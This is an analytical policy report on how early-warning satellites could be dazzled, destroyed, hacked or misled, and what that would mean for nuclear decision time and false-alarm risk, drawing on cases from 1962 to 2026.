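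Distance gives less protection against dazzling than against damage, because a warning sensor must be sensitive enough to detect a missile's exhaust from 36,000 kilometres away. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union swamped sensors on American warning satellites. Press reports blamed lasers, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. The episode shows that a bright source on the ground can interfere with a satellite at that height, and that locating the source is easier than identifying it.

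The Space Force says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors. It judges that by the mid-to-late 2020s China could have some powerful enough to damage satellite structures. Russia may deploy more powerful lasers by 2030.

A directed-energy weapon in orbit would remove much of the protection that distance gives. A laser 100 kilometres from its target would hit it with a beam about 130,000 times as intense as the same laser would from 36,000 kilometres, with no air to weaken it. *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026) reports a DIA warning that China could use such weapons against satellites by the end of the decade. That is a forecast, and nobody has publicly shown a working example. Chinese state media replied that the United States has itself acknowledged deploying weapons in orbit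 and uses such warnings to justify its own build-up (Deng, 2026, *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*). The American programme is real, but it doesn't affect whether the DIA is right about China's.

### Why most interceptors stop at low orbit

An interceptor destroys a satellite by colliding with it. It needs no explosive, because an object in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second, and at that speed each kilogram carries nearly seven times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. At a panel held by CSIS, a Washington research institute, *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation listed the four countries with destructive test programmes and the dates of their first tests: the United States in 1959, the Soviet Union in 1963, China in 2007 and India in 2019. None of them has destroyed another country's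 satellite in war.

The damage from an interceptor is permanent, and the debris can hit other spacecraft. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from anti-satellite tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit. Russia's test of its Nudol interceptor in November 2021 produced about 1,500 of the pieces and endangered the crews of the International Space Station and China's station, including Russia's own cosmonauts. Such an attack would be almost impossible to hide, because infrared satellites would detect the launch and radars would track the wreckage.

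The Chinese satellite destroyed in 2007 was about 860 kilometres up. The main warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, more than forty times as high. Without air resistance, a rocket that burns out near the ground and coasts straight up to height *h* has to reach a speed of √(2*GM*(1/*R* − 1/(*R* + *h*))), where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius. To reach 860 kilometres, it needs a speed of 3.9 kilometres a second, and the climb takes about eight minutes. To reach geostationary height, it needs 10.3 kilometres a second, and the climb takes about four hours. The higher climb takes seven times as much energy per kilogram of payload.

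China may be able to hit satellites in high orbits. In 2013 it launched an object that peaked at 30,000 kilometres, and the Space Force regards the launch as a possible sign of a basic capability against higher orbits. The DIA assesses that China probably intends to field weapons that can reach 36,000 kilometres. But reaching that height is much easier than hitting a satellite there, and no country has publicly hit one at that height.

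Travel time is a bigger obstacle to a surprise attack than rocket size. A larger rocket could cut an interceptor's trip to geostationary orbit from four hours to perhaps two, but an intercontinental missile arrives in half an hour. An attacker would have to launch its interceptors well over an hour before its missiles to blind the warning satellites first, and those satellites would be able to see the interceptors launch. The victim would lose the satellites but would have more warning than they could have given by detecting the missiles.

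Warning satellites in highly elliptical orbits come close to the Earth once per orbit, and an interceptor designed for low orbit might reach them then. But they make that pass over the southern hemisphere, far from Russian, Chinese and American launch sites, and at about ten kilometres a second. The low-orbit tracking satellites that the United States is developing would be easier to hit, although an attacker would need many interceptors to make much difference.

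### Weapons that are already in orbit

A weapon already in orbit can skip that climb and wait near its target for months before ramming it, firing something at it, or jamming or dazzling it from close range. The Soviet Union tested satellites that destroyed targets in this way during the Cold War. According to the Space Force, Russia placed probable prototypes of such weapons in low orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The four most recent went into orbits matching those of American national security satellites, and one ejected an object near a Russian satellite during a weapons test.

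Matching orbits are worrying because a satellite needs a lot of fuel to change its orbital plane. Turning an orbit through an angle θ takes a change in speed of 2*v* sin(θ/2), where *v* is the orbital speed. In low orbit, a turn of ten degrees requires 1.3 kilometres a second, more than most satellites can manage with all their fuel. A satellite launched into its target's plane does not need to make that turn. Clayton Swope, speaking on the CSIS panel, considered a shared plane more alarming than two satellites from one country manoeuvring around each other, because an ordinary broadband or imaging satellite would have no reason to be in the target's plane.

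Geostationary satellites all orbit in nearly the same plane, above the equator, so another satellite in that belt can drift towards a warning satellite using little fuel. Russia launched a satellite in June 2025 into an unusual high orbit that passes close to American and allied satellites in the belt, and several experimental Chinese satellites have made large, rapid manoeuvres there. These manoeuvres may have been meant to inspect satellites, eavesdrop on them or practise capturing them. General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command testified to the Senate that American and partner systems are at risk "in all orbital regimes". For the geostationary belt, satellites like these are better evidence for that claim than ground-launched interceptors are.

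Trackers can usually identify the owner of a nearby satellite because they have followed it since launch, but they cannot determine its purpose. France, Germany, Japan and India are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites, which would protect valuable satellites but could also attack others. Swope also warned that much of what threat reports cover may be technology demonstrations that never become weapons. If a warning satellite suddenly failed while a foreign satellite was a few kilometres away, its operators might suspect an attack but be unable to rule out a fault.

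### What a nuclear explosion in space would and would not reach

Detonating a nuclear weapon in space is the only method that could disable a large part of a constellation of thousands of satellites at once. Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so most of the energy escapes as X-rays, which damage satellites in direct view. The X-rays weaken with the square of the distance. The explosion also releases electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in a belt. Satellites that pass through the belt absorb radiation on every orbit, and their electronics and solar panels fail over the following weeks and months.

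Radiation from a nuclear explosion in space can disable satellites, as the United States found in July 1962 when it exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Telstar, an early communications satellite, was launched the day after the explosion and still failed within eight months.

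The intelligence community assesses that a nuclear explosion in space would harm satellites belonging to all countries, which is right. The Space Force calls the Russian weapon a potential threat to all satellites, but the danger to a satellite depends partly on its altitude. Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite that has attracted speculation about hidden nuclear weapons, orbits at roughly 2,000 kilometres. If the weapon went off at that height, a geostationary satellite would be at least 33,800 kilometres away, and the X-rays reaching it would be more than a thousand times weaker than at 1,000 kilometres from the explosion.

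The trapped electrons would also mostly stay low. They follow magnetic field lines, and a line that passes through the explosion at distance *r* from the Earth's centre and magnetic latitude λ crosses the magnetic equator at about *r*/cos²λ from the centre. An explosion 2,000 kilometres above the magnetic equator would therefore fill a belt at around that height. If the explosion were at the same height but at a magnetic latitude of 45 degrees, the belt would extend to about 10,000 kilometres, still well below the GPS satellites at 20,200 kilometres. An explosion nearer the magnetic poles could send electrons higher, but they would spread through a much larger volume.

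A nuclear explosion in low orbit would probably leave America's geostationary warning satellites in working order, though the flash could temporarily dazzle sensors pointing towards it. The explosion would also disturb the upper atmosphere enough to disrupt some radio links and radars for minutes or hours. The lasting damage would be to imaging satellites, communications constellations such as Starlink and the planned low-orbit tracking satellites. A weapon detonated in the geostationary belt, however, would threaten the warning satellites at close range.

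This pattern of damage may explain why Russia might want such a weapon, since interceptors are poorly suited to attacking a constellation of thousands of satellites. The intelligence community thinks that Ukraine's use of Starlink and American plans for hundreds of missile-defence satellites are probably making rivals more interested in defeating large constellations. The warning about "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) appears to come from the DIA's report.

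The usual objection is that a nuclear explosion in orbit would damage Russia's own satellites. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, makes this point in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) and adds that China's satellites would suffer too. *Atomwaffen im All* (Schöningh, 2026) also argues that an explosion would be far too risky for Russia. Russia might even lose more of its warning from space than the United States, because several of its warning satellites are in highly elliptical orbits and would cross the radiation belt created by the explosion twice in every circuit. These are good reasons not to use the weapon in peacetime or a limited war, but they are weaker for a government that believes it is about to lose a major war, particularly if it depends less on satellites than its enemy does.

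### The reports of a December launch

American officials first disclosed the Russian project in early 2024, and the Space Force still described it in July 2026 as under development. On 23 November 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that it was much further along. *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026) traces their account to intelligence warnings from early November that some NATO states had shared. According to the warnings, Russia has kept a fully built nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, near Moscow for several years, and could launch it within 60 days and have it working soon afterwards. The German military's space command judged that Russia could launch it before the end of December.

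Lewis points out that the stories differ on how likely a launch is. They report that Russia "could" launch, that Western services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. None gives the probability or level of confidence that the analysts attached to the judgement. The difference matters because a satellite that has been ready for years could presumably have been launched already. A decision to launch it would be the new development, and the public evidence for that decision is the thinnest.

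The Kremlin dismissed the reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026), and the Russian embassy in Berlin called them unfounded. Russia would be expected to deny them whether or not they were true, since the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The German government neither confirmed nor denied the details. MOZ's *Nach Medienberichten* (2026) reported that it took the warnings "very seriously" but cautioned against excessive nervousness.

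Launching the satellite would give Russia a weapon that it could keep in orbit as a threat, but the launch itself would not damage anything. The United States has no tested response to a nuclear explosion in space, according to a war-gaming study covered in *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (Livingstone, 2026). On 6 December, *Rusia desplegaría un arma nuclear en el espacio* (Corradini, 2026) still described the launch as possible before the end of the year. Counted from early November, the 60 days end in early January 2027.

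## Can an adversary take over a satellite or feed it false data?

Neither the accounts of known incidents nor the Secure World Foundation's summary of its 2026 survey includes a public case of a hijacked early-warning satellite. Intruders have broken into networks that serve other satellites, and in one disputed case someone may have come close to commanding a spacecraft. These incidents are easy to overstate because people use "hijacking" for four different things: sending commands to a satellite, breaking into its ground network, altering the data it delivers, and physically moving it.

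To command a satellite, an intruder must send an instruction that its computer accepts as genuine. The intruder can send it through the control centre, which already has the right equipment and codes. Breaking into a ground network takes an ordinary security weakness, such as a stolen password. The intruder can also transmit from somewhere else and imitate the control centre, but on a well-protected satellite this would require secret keys. Moving a satellite without commanding it takes another spacecraft. Altering data requires access at some point between the sensor and the person reading the screen, and may not involve the satellite at all.

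| What the attacker does | Access needed | Closest public case |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the satellite | Its control centre, or a transmitter and valid codes | Terra, 2008: someone reportedly completed every step needed to send commands, but sent none |
| Breaks into the ground network | Computers that run the service | Viasat, 2022: tens of thousands of modems stopped working |
| Alters the data | Any point between sensor and user | OPS-SAT, 2023: a team replaced an image in a supervised test |
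| Moves the satellite | A spacecraft that can dock with it or grip it | SJ-21, 2022: China towed away its own dead satellite |

### The Landsat-7 and Terra incidents

Landsat-7 and Terra are American satellites that observe the Earth for environmental research. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2011), which reports to Congress, described four episodes of interference with them, relying mainly on an Air Force briefing. Landsat-7 experienced at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008, and the first episode went undiscovered until after the second. Terra experienced at least two minutes in June 2008 and at least nine that October. In both Terra episodes, according to the commission, the responsible party completed all the steps required to command the satellite but issued no commands.

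The commission included these events in a report on China because the techniques resembled ones that Chinese military writers had recommended, but it had no evidence of who was responsible. In *Hacked Satellites?*, Grego (2011) pointed out that the commission's source for those recommendations was a single book by an academic administrator with little influence on Chinese doctrine. China also had little to gain, since anyone could download Landsat's pictures and China had run a ground station that helped collect them. NASA confirmed two "suspicious events" on Terra but did not call them hacking, and Grego thought a software fault or an operator's mistake could not be ruled out.

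Drafts of the commission's report traced the interference to a commercial ground station on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. The station's operator told reporters it had found no sign of an intrusion, according to The Register's *Inside the mysterious US satellite hacking case* (2011), and the commission dropped the reference. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, said the military could not attribute the incidents. The operator served more than 60 satellites. Grego noted that the commission never said whether any of the others had trouble, which would have been an important clue.

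Grego is right that the case against China is very weak. The claim that someone could have commanded Terra is stronger, because it is specific and came from the Air Force. NASA's statement that no commands reached the satellite is consistent with it. The incident may still have been an accident. Grego also argued that the incidents reveal little about military satellites, which the government presumably operates itself and keeps off the internet. That is probably true of warning satellites, but it is an assumption, because those systems are secret.

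A 2023 test by the European Space Agency shows more clearly what an intruder could do once inside a satellite. The agency let a team from the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which outside groups try out software (ESA, 2023). The team uploaded a program that looked harmless but contained a weakness, then used it to reach the satellite's control software. The team replaced a picture from the camera and turned the spacecraft away from its normal direction. Either action would be serious on a warning satellite. From geostationary orbit, the Earth is only about 17 degrees across, so a 17-degree turn would take the whole planet out of view of a sensor that just covers it.

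The team had advantages that a real attacker would lack. ESA lets outsiders run software on this satellite and no other, and it gave the team inside information and an identical copy to practise on. ESA also knew about the attack in advance and restored the satellite afterwards. The test is therefore useful evidence of the damage an intruder could do from inside a satellite's control software, but it provides very little evidence of how hard it would be to break into that software on a military satellite.

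### Why intruders usually attack the ground network

The best-documented attack on a satellite service began on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It hit the broadband service that the American company Viasat sold through the KA-SAT satellite. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that an intruder exploited a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network used to manage customers' equipment, and simultaneously sent many home modems commands that overwrote data in their memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. The United States and its allies later blamed Russia.

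Viasat found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the satellite. Government customers on the same satellite kept their service, and a factory reset could restore the modems, although the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker. For the people who lost their connection, the result was much the same as if the satellite had failed. A warning network sends its data through a few guarded stations and command centres instead of a mass of home modems, so an intruder has fewer ways in, but each one is more important.

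A much larger claim followed within a week. On 1 March 2022 NB65, a group affiliated with the hacker collective Anonymous, said it had shut down the control centre of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, and that Russia had lost control of its spy satellites. Voice of America's *Russian Space Chief Flip-Flops on Satellite Hack* reports that Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the agency, first denied everything and then admitted a breach, but only of a system for testing urban transport technology. His changing story is a reason to distrust the denial, but it isn't evidence for the hackers' claim, which remains unproven. Rogozin also said that taking any country's satellites offline was "a reason for war". Even a false claim to have hacked a satellite could therefore be dangerous in a crisis.

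*The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia–Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025, aimed at 72 organisations on both sides. Some of the attackers were amateurs. One pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that supplies radar images to Ukraine, but published the address of a European Space Agency website instead. In January 2026 Iran briefly cut people off from Starlink by spoofing their terminals, which did not require control of a satellite.

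The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey also covers large thefts of data from ESA. Space.com's *Cyberthieves hit European Space Agency, stealing hundreds of gigabytes of data* reports that a hacker published more than 200 gigabytes of the agency's software, passwords and documents in December 2025, and that a criminal group soon took another 500 gigabytes, including operating procedures and details of spacecraft. Clémence Poirier, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told the site that the material did not look highly critical. Poirier said attackers could combine it with data from later thefts to plan an attack on a space system, but "we are not there yet".

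Many communications satellites send data unencrypted. For *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues put a consumer dish on a roof in San Diego and recorded signals coming down from 39 geostationary satellites. They picked up phone calls, text messages, and tracking data from military systems that watch coastal shipping. An unencrypted link may also lack any check on who sent the data, which would make forgery easier, but the researchers only listened and did not test this.

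None of the accounts of these incidents mentions AI, so they give no direct evidence that AI hacking has changed the danger to satellites. If it does, the effect will probably appear first in ground networks, where the known intrusions relied on faulty settings and may have used stolen passwords. AI is also good at finding the few documents that matter among hundreds of gigabytes of stolen ones. Its skill at finding software flaws would help an attacker less against a satellite whose control network is cut off from the internet and whose commands require a secret key.

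### Towing a satellite, or just visiting

In January 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite in the geostationary belt and pulled it about 3,000 kilometres higher, according to commercial tracking data reported by SpaceNews. Operators normally retire satellites to an orbit only about 300 kilometres above the belt. The tow needed little energy, because raising the high point of a geostationary orbit by 3,000 kilometres takes a speed change of roughly 50 metres a second, a small fraction of what a ten-degree turn requires in low orbit.

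Seizing a rival's working satellite would be harder. SJ-21's target belonged to China and could not move away. The operation was also slow and easy to observe. SJ-21 approached in late December and made its large engine burn on 22 January, and a private American telescope network tracked it. An attacker could not use this method to blind a warning system by surprise. But the operation shows that China can dock with an object that was not built for docking, and clearing away a dead satellite takes the same skills as removing a live one. Todd Harrison, then at CSIS, told Breaking Defense in *China's SJ-21 tugs dead satellite out of GEO belt* (2022) that observers could be sure of what the satellite did, but that its purpose was "a more subjective assessment".

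China continued to practise docking satellites in the second half of 2025, when SJ-21 docked with SJ-25. Samson and Brett say one is thought to have refuelled the other, which would be the first refuelling in geostationary orbit. China has not commented. Refuelling could extend a satellite's life or let a craft like SJ-21 visit more targets.

Russia has mostly used close approaches to listen. Two satellites called Luch, launched in 2014 and 2023, have spent months at a time beside European communications satellites, sometimes within five kilometres. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) classes them as surveillance craft, not weapons. An eavesdropper has good reason to go into orbit, because a ground station sends commands upwards in a narrow beam that someone listening from the ground will mostly miss. At 14 gigahertz, a commercial satellite uplink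 frequency, the beam from a nine-metre dish is roughly 100 kilometres wide at geostationary orbit, so a craft five kilometres from the target receives the signal about as well as the target does.

Major General Michael Traut, head of Germany's space command, thinks the Luch satellites have probably intercepted command links, and RAND warns that Russia could copy the signals to disrupt European satellites later. A well-designed link attaches a fresh code to every command, so the satellite would reject a recording. Older commercial satellites may have weaker protection. Warning satellites should have the best protection available, although no government publishes the details.

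American inspection satellites have also come within ten kilometres of other satellites in the geostationary belt. A Chinese study covered by SpaceNews counted 14 potential American approaches to Chinese satellites in 2020 and 2021 and described them as threats. China calls its warning satellites communications satellites, so the public cannot easily tell whether any of these approaches involved a warning satellite.

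An approach to a warning satellite is ambiguous because inspection, eavesdropping, refuelling and attack can all begin with the same manoeuvres. The length of the visit gives some indication of its purpose. RAND notes that an inspection satellite normally takes its pictures and leaves, which is why the Luch satellites' long visits look like eavesdropping, but a weapon waiting for orders could also stay for a long time. A craft five kilometres away would reach its target in nearly an hour and a half at one metre a second, or in about eight minutes at ten metres a second. Operators who waited for the final approach to learn its purpose could have very little time to respond, but moving the warning satellite at every visit would use up fuel and might disturb its observations.

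### Isolated computers and corrupted data

Specialists disagree about how far these weaknesses extend to nuclear forces. Russian authors writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center around 2017 judged that the command systems of nuclear forces are isolated and well protected, and so "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". They considered the radio channels that control satellites more exposed, especially those of early-warning satellites. Someone who disabled these channels, or used them to create a false warning, could start an unintended nuclear war. They thought this danger would deter the major powers, and that terrorists or a rogue state were more likely to try. Such attackers would also find it hardest to break into a military satellite's control link.

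Isolation keeps outsiders from logging in, but a warning centre still has to accept data from its satellites and radars, and false data could arrive through those same links. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a study of how network design affects nuclear risk, concludes that attacks exploiting trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. The Russian authors also feared false warnings, so the disagreement is mainly over how much reassurance isolation should give. They conceded that secrecy prevented them from saying anything specific about cyber threats to nuclear command, so their confidence in isolation is hard to check.

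The study argues that the danger depends on how a network is laid out. A few large hubs are efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables one can cripple much of the system. Many small hubs with several routes between them survive attacks better but cost more. The study predicts the highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use where a network has a few large hubs and handles both nuclear and conventional missions. American missile warning seems to fit, since the same infrared satellites and control station serve both nuclear warning and regional wars.

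The study also cites research on real operations, war games and survey experiments, which found little sign that cyberattacks make crises more violent. Possible reasons include their limited physical effects and the weaker emotional reaction they provoke. This is good evidence about cyberattacks in general, but a forged report of incoming missiles would put its victim under far more pressure than a crashed network or a stolen file.

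Such a forgery would be difficult. An intruder would have to invent missiles with believable brightness, launch points and headings, and make them appear in the data from every satellite watching the area. Even then, if the fake attack appeared to come from another continent, the northern radars should find no missiles at about minute 15. The radars would also still detect a real attack that an intruder had hidden from the satellites. It would be easier to damage confidence in the system, which would not require forging any missiles. If crews discovered the intrusion, they would have reason to doubt the network's true reports as well as any false ones.

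Radar is therefore the main protection against false satellite data, as long as it can confirm an attack in time. The Russian authors warned that it might not confirm an attack by long-range hypersonic gliders in time, because they fly much lower than ballistic missile warheads. A state that planned to launch its missiles before the gliders arrived would then have to decide using satellite data alone.

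## What do leaders lose when warning satellites fail or mislead?

A warning system can miss an attack, report one that isn't happening, or report one that nobody can confirm before leaders must decide how to respond. Blinding a satellite can lead to a missed attack if no radar covers the area. If a radar does cover it, operators have no satellite data to confirm the radar's alarm. Tampering with data could produce a false report, although the best-known false alarms came from ordinary faults and misread signals.

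The United States could still retaliate after an attack that its warning satellites missed, but its leaders would lose the chance to get bombers off the ground or launch silo missiles before the warheads arrived. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, a set of lecture slides, summarises a 1987 study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter estimated that the Soviet Union might target about 2,300 American command posts, communications sites and warning sensors, and concluded that an attack on them could delay retaliation but not prevent it. By Hayes's figures for 2018, submarines carried 70 per cent of American long-range warheads and silo missiles 26 per cent. Some submarines are always in port, but those at sea would still have hundreds of warheads. China has less to fall back on at sea, so a missed attack would weaken its ability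 to retaliate more.

A false report of an attack is more dangerous, because it could lead a government to start a nuclear war by mistake. When leaders cannot confirm a report, waiting risks losing their silo missiles, and launching risks firing at a country that has not attacked.

### Eight minutes instead of twenty-two

If every American sensor works and launching takes seven minutes, the president has about 22 minutes between the first satellite alarm of an intercontinental attack and the last moment to order the launch of the silo missiles. Without satellites, the first alarm comes from the northern radars at about minute 15. The deadline stays at minute 23, so the president loses 14 of the 22 minutes.

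| | Intercontinental attack, satellites working | Intercontinental attack, radar only | Submarine 2,000 km away, satellites working | Submarine 2,000 km away, radar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm (minutes after launch) | 1 | 15 | 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Last moment to order silo missiles out | 23 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes to assess and decide | 22 | 8 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Does a second kind of sensor confirm in time? | Yes, at minute 15 | No | Barely | No |

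The president would lose an even larger share of the time, because some of the warning time goes to work that nobody can skip. If crews need four minutes to identify the missiles and start the first conference, the time left for a decision falls from 18 minutes to four. Radar measures a missile's path directly, which might speed up the assessment, but without an earlier alarm, nobody would have started looking for the president. If a launch took 15 minutes, as in the more pessimistic Cold War estimate, the president would have no time to decide.

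Losing a single satellite would do less harm. According to Hayes, Strategic Command relies on stereo coverage, in which two satellites observe the same exhaust plume from different angles. If one were lost, the other could still detect the launch but would locate the missile less precisely.

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction also requires the parts of the network that are meant to survive an attack to keep reporting accurately and continuously until the enemy physically destroys them, but it allows "potentially degraded timeliness". This makes sense for a government prepared to absorb a strike and respond later, because a slow report does it much less harm than a wrong one, but it does not help a government that plans to launch on warning, since an accurate report at minute 24 comes too late.

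### What an alarm is worth without a satellite

Leaders lose more than minutes, because the likelihood that a radar alarm signals a real attack depends on what has happened to the satellites. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given hour of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. The satellites and the radars each detect 95 per cent of attacks, each give a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the hours without one, and err independently.

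In ten million such hours, about 1,000 would contain an attack, and the satellites would detect 950 of them. The other 9,999,000 hours would produce 9,999 false alarms, so about 9 per cent of satellite alarms (950 out of 10,949) would be real. The radars would also detect about 903 of those 950 attacks but repeat only about ten of the false alarms, so when both systems gave an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99 per cent. If the radars gave an alarm while working satellites detected nothing, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent, because the satellites would probably have detected a real attack.

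Suppose instead that someone has blinded the satellites, and that such blinding is 50 times more likely just before an attack than at other times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of an attack by how many times more likely each piece of evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The blinding multiplies them by 50 and the radar alarm by 950 (0.95 ÷ 0.001), giving odds of 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83 per cent.

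| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% |
| Satellite alarm, before radar could detect anything | 9% |
| Satellite and radar alarms | 99% |
| Radar alarm; working satellites detect nothing | 0.5% |
| Radar alarm; satellites out of action for an unrelated reason | 9% |
| Radar alarm; someone has blinded the satellites | 83% |

The radar data are identical in the last three rows. Losing the satellites for an innocent reason raises the chance of an attack from 0.5 to 9 per cent, because there are no satellite data to check the radars against. The rest of the rise, from 9 to 83 per cent, comes from treating the blinding as a sign of attack. An operator who could not tell whether a fault or an attack had blinded the satellites would not know whether to use 9 or 83 per cent.

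The factor of 50 is the weakest number in the example. With a factor of ten, the result is about 49 per cent, and with five it is 32 per cent. The right value depends on how often a state would blind satellites without planning a nuclear strike, and there are no past cases to estimate that from. The result also depends on the false alarm rate, which the example assumes is about nine a year from each system. At the rate of one a year that Lawrence Lynn predicted in the Nixon White House, a satellite alarm alone would give about 45 per cent in the same crisis.

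The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends most on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a quiet period, when the chance is 1 in 10 million per hour (about one attack in 1,100 years), alarms from both systems would raise the probability to only 8 per cent. In a crisis so severe that the hourly chance was 1 in 100, a single alarm would raise it to 91 per cent. Political judgement and intelligence about an enemy's preparations therefore strongly affect the estimate, and leaders would still have both if a satellite were blinded. But a false alarm is also more convincing in a crisis, when interference with satellites is most likely.

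### Errors that share a cause

The 99 per cent figure holds only if the two systems err independently. Suppose that one in ten of the satellites' false alarms comes from a fault that also creates a false radar report, perhaps in a computer that handles both. Two false alarms would then coincide about once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall from 99 to about 47 per cent. If the shared fault caused only one in a hundred, the chance would be 89 per cent. A second sensor still helps in both cases, but in the first, leaders who assumed the systems were independent would be nearly certain of an attack when the odds were close to even.

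Satellites and radars can also miss an attack for the same reason. An enemy able to blind the satellites might jam the radars too, in which case the lack of an alarm from either would be weak evidence that no attack was under way.

Ashton Carter worried less about every sensor giving the same false report than about some sensors failing and leaving the staff with a mix of true and false data. According to the study, as quoted by Hayes, "conflicting sensor data are not an aberration, but the norm". The sensors of the 1980s were too imprecise and poorly calibrated to agree, and the commander of NORAD expected their assessments to differ widely. After a real nuclear explosion, the staff would find it even harder to tell a limited attack from an all-out one.

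Carter also warned that adding too many sensors could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, because the sensors would produce conflicting reports and require more complicated software. That is a fair objection to sending another stream of data through the same processor. It applies less to a sensor whose operators can be reached separately by telephone, and past false alarms show why that connection matters.

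### The false alarms of 1962, 1979 and 1980

Hayes's slides take two American cases from Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. A software test was simulating such a launch just as a satellite appeared on the screen. Nobody had told the crew to expect the satellite, and other radars that could have checked the report were not working. Strategic Air Command had already received the warning. The alarm ended when the predicted time of impact passed and no one detected an explosion.

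On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a backup command centre showed a full-scale Soviet attack from silos and submarines. Technicians had been testing software on a new computer that also supported the live displays. Ten fighters took off. Officers ended the alert after six minutes by contacting the radar and satellite sites directly. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, but only after officers had declared the alarm false. NORAD could never reproduce the fault.

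In 1979, sensor data showed that the computer's attack warning was false, and the satellites were essential to establishing this so quickly. Six minutes after a launch from Soviet silos, the northern radars would not yet have detected any missiles, so they could not have distinguished a real attack from a false alarm. Without satellites, the radars could have ruled out missiles from nearby submarines within a few minutes, but they could not have ruled out intercontinental missiles until about minute 15. Leaders who lose a satellite to blinding therefore lose early evidence that there is no attack, as well as early evidence of a real one.

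In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, and the displays at different command centres did not match. Officers checked with NORAD, whose sensors showed no attack. The fault returned on 6 June, and engineers traced it to a cheap chip in a communications computer. To check its lines, the computer constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

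The engineers could have prevented this by giving test messages a different format. A second kind of sensor would not have helped if its reports had passed through the same chip. Human judgement mattered because officers saw that the numbers made no sense, but they relied on the sensors to be sure.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Jimmy Carter, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, who worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A military aide called Brzezinski in the middle of the night to report a few hundred Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

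### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the satellite system. Shortly after midnight, computers at a control centre south of Moscow reported one missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell senior officers whether the attack was real.

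Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He said in later interviews that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that the satellite system was new and not fully trustworthy. Staff watching the satellite's images could not find a missile. Ground radars later detected no missiles, but Petrov had to decide before they could have detected a real attack. Investigators later blamed the alert on sunlight reflected from high clouds in a rare alignment with the satellite's line of sight.

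Petrov judged the alarm to be false, and the radars later confirmed it. He considered the number of missiles reported, which the calculation above leaves out. An attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union would have involved hundreds of missiles, so a report of five was far more likely to be a fault. The same reasoning would fail against a small opening strike on leaders or command centres. The incident is good evidence that a person can recognise a false alarm. It is much weaker evidence that war would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack, because he had no authority to launch missiles and later stages of the Soviet system might have caught the error.

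In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

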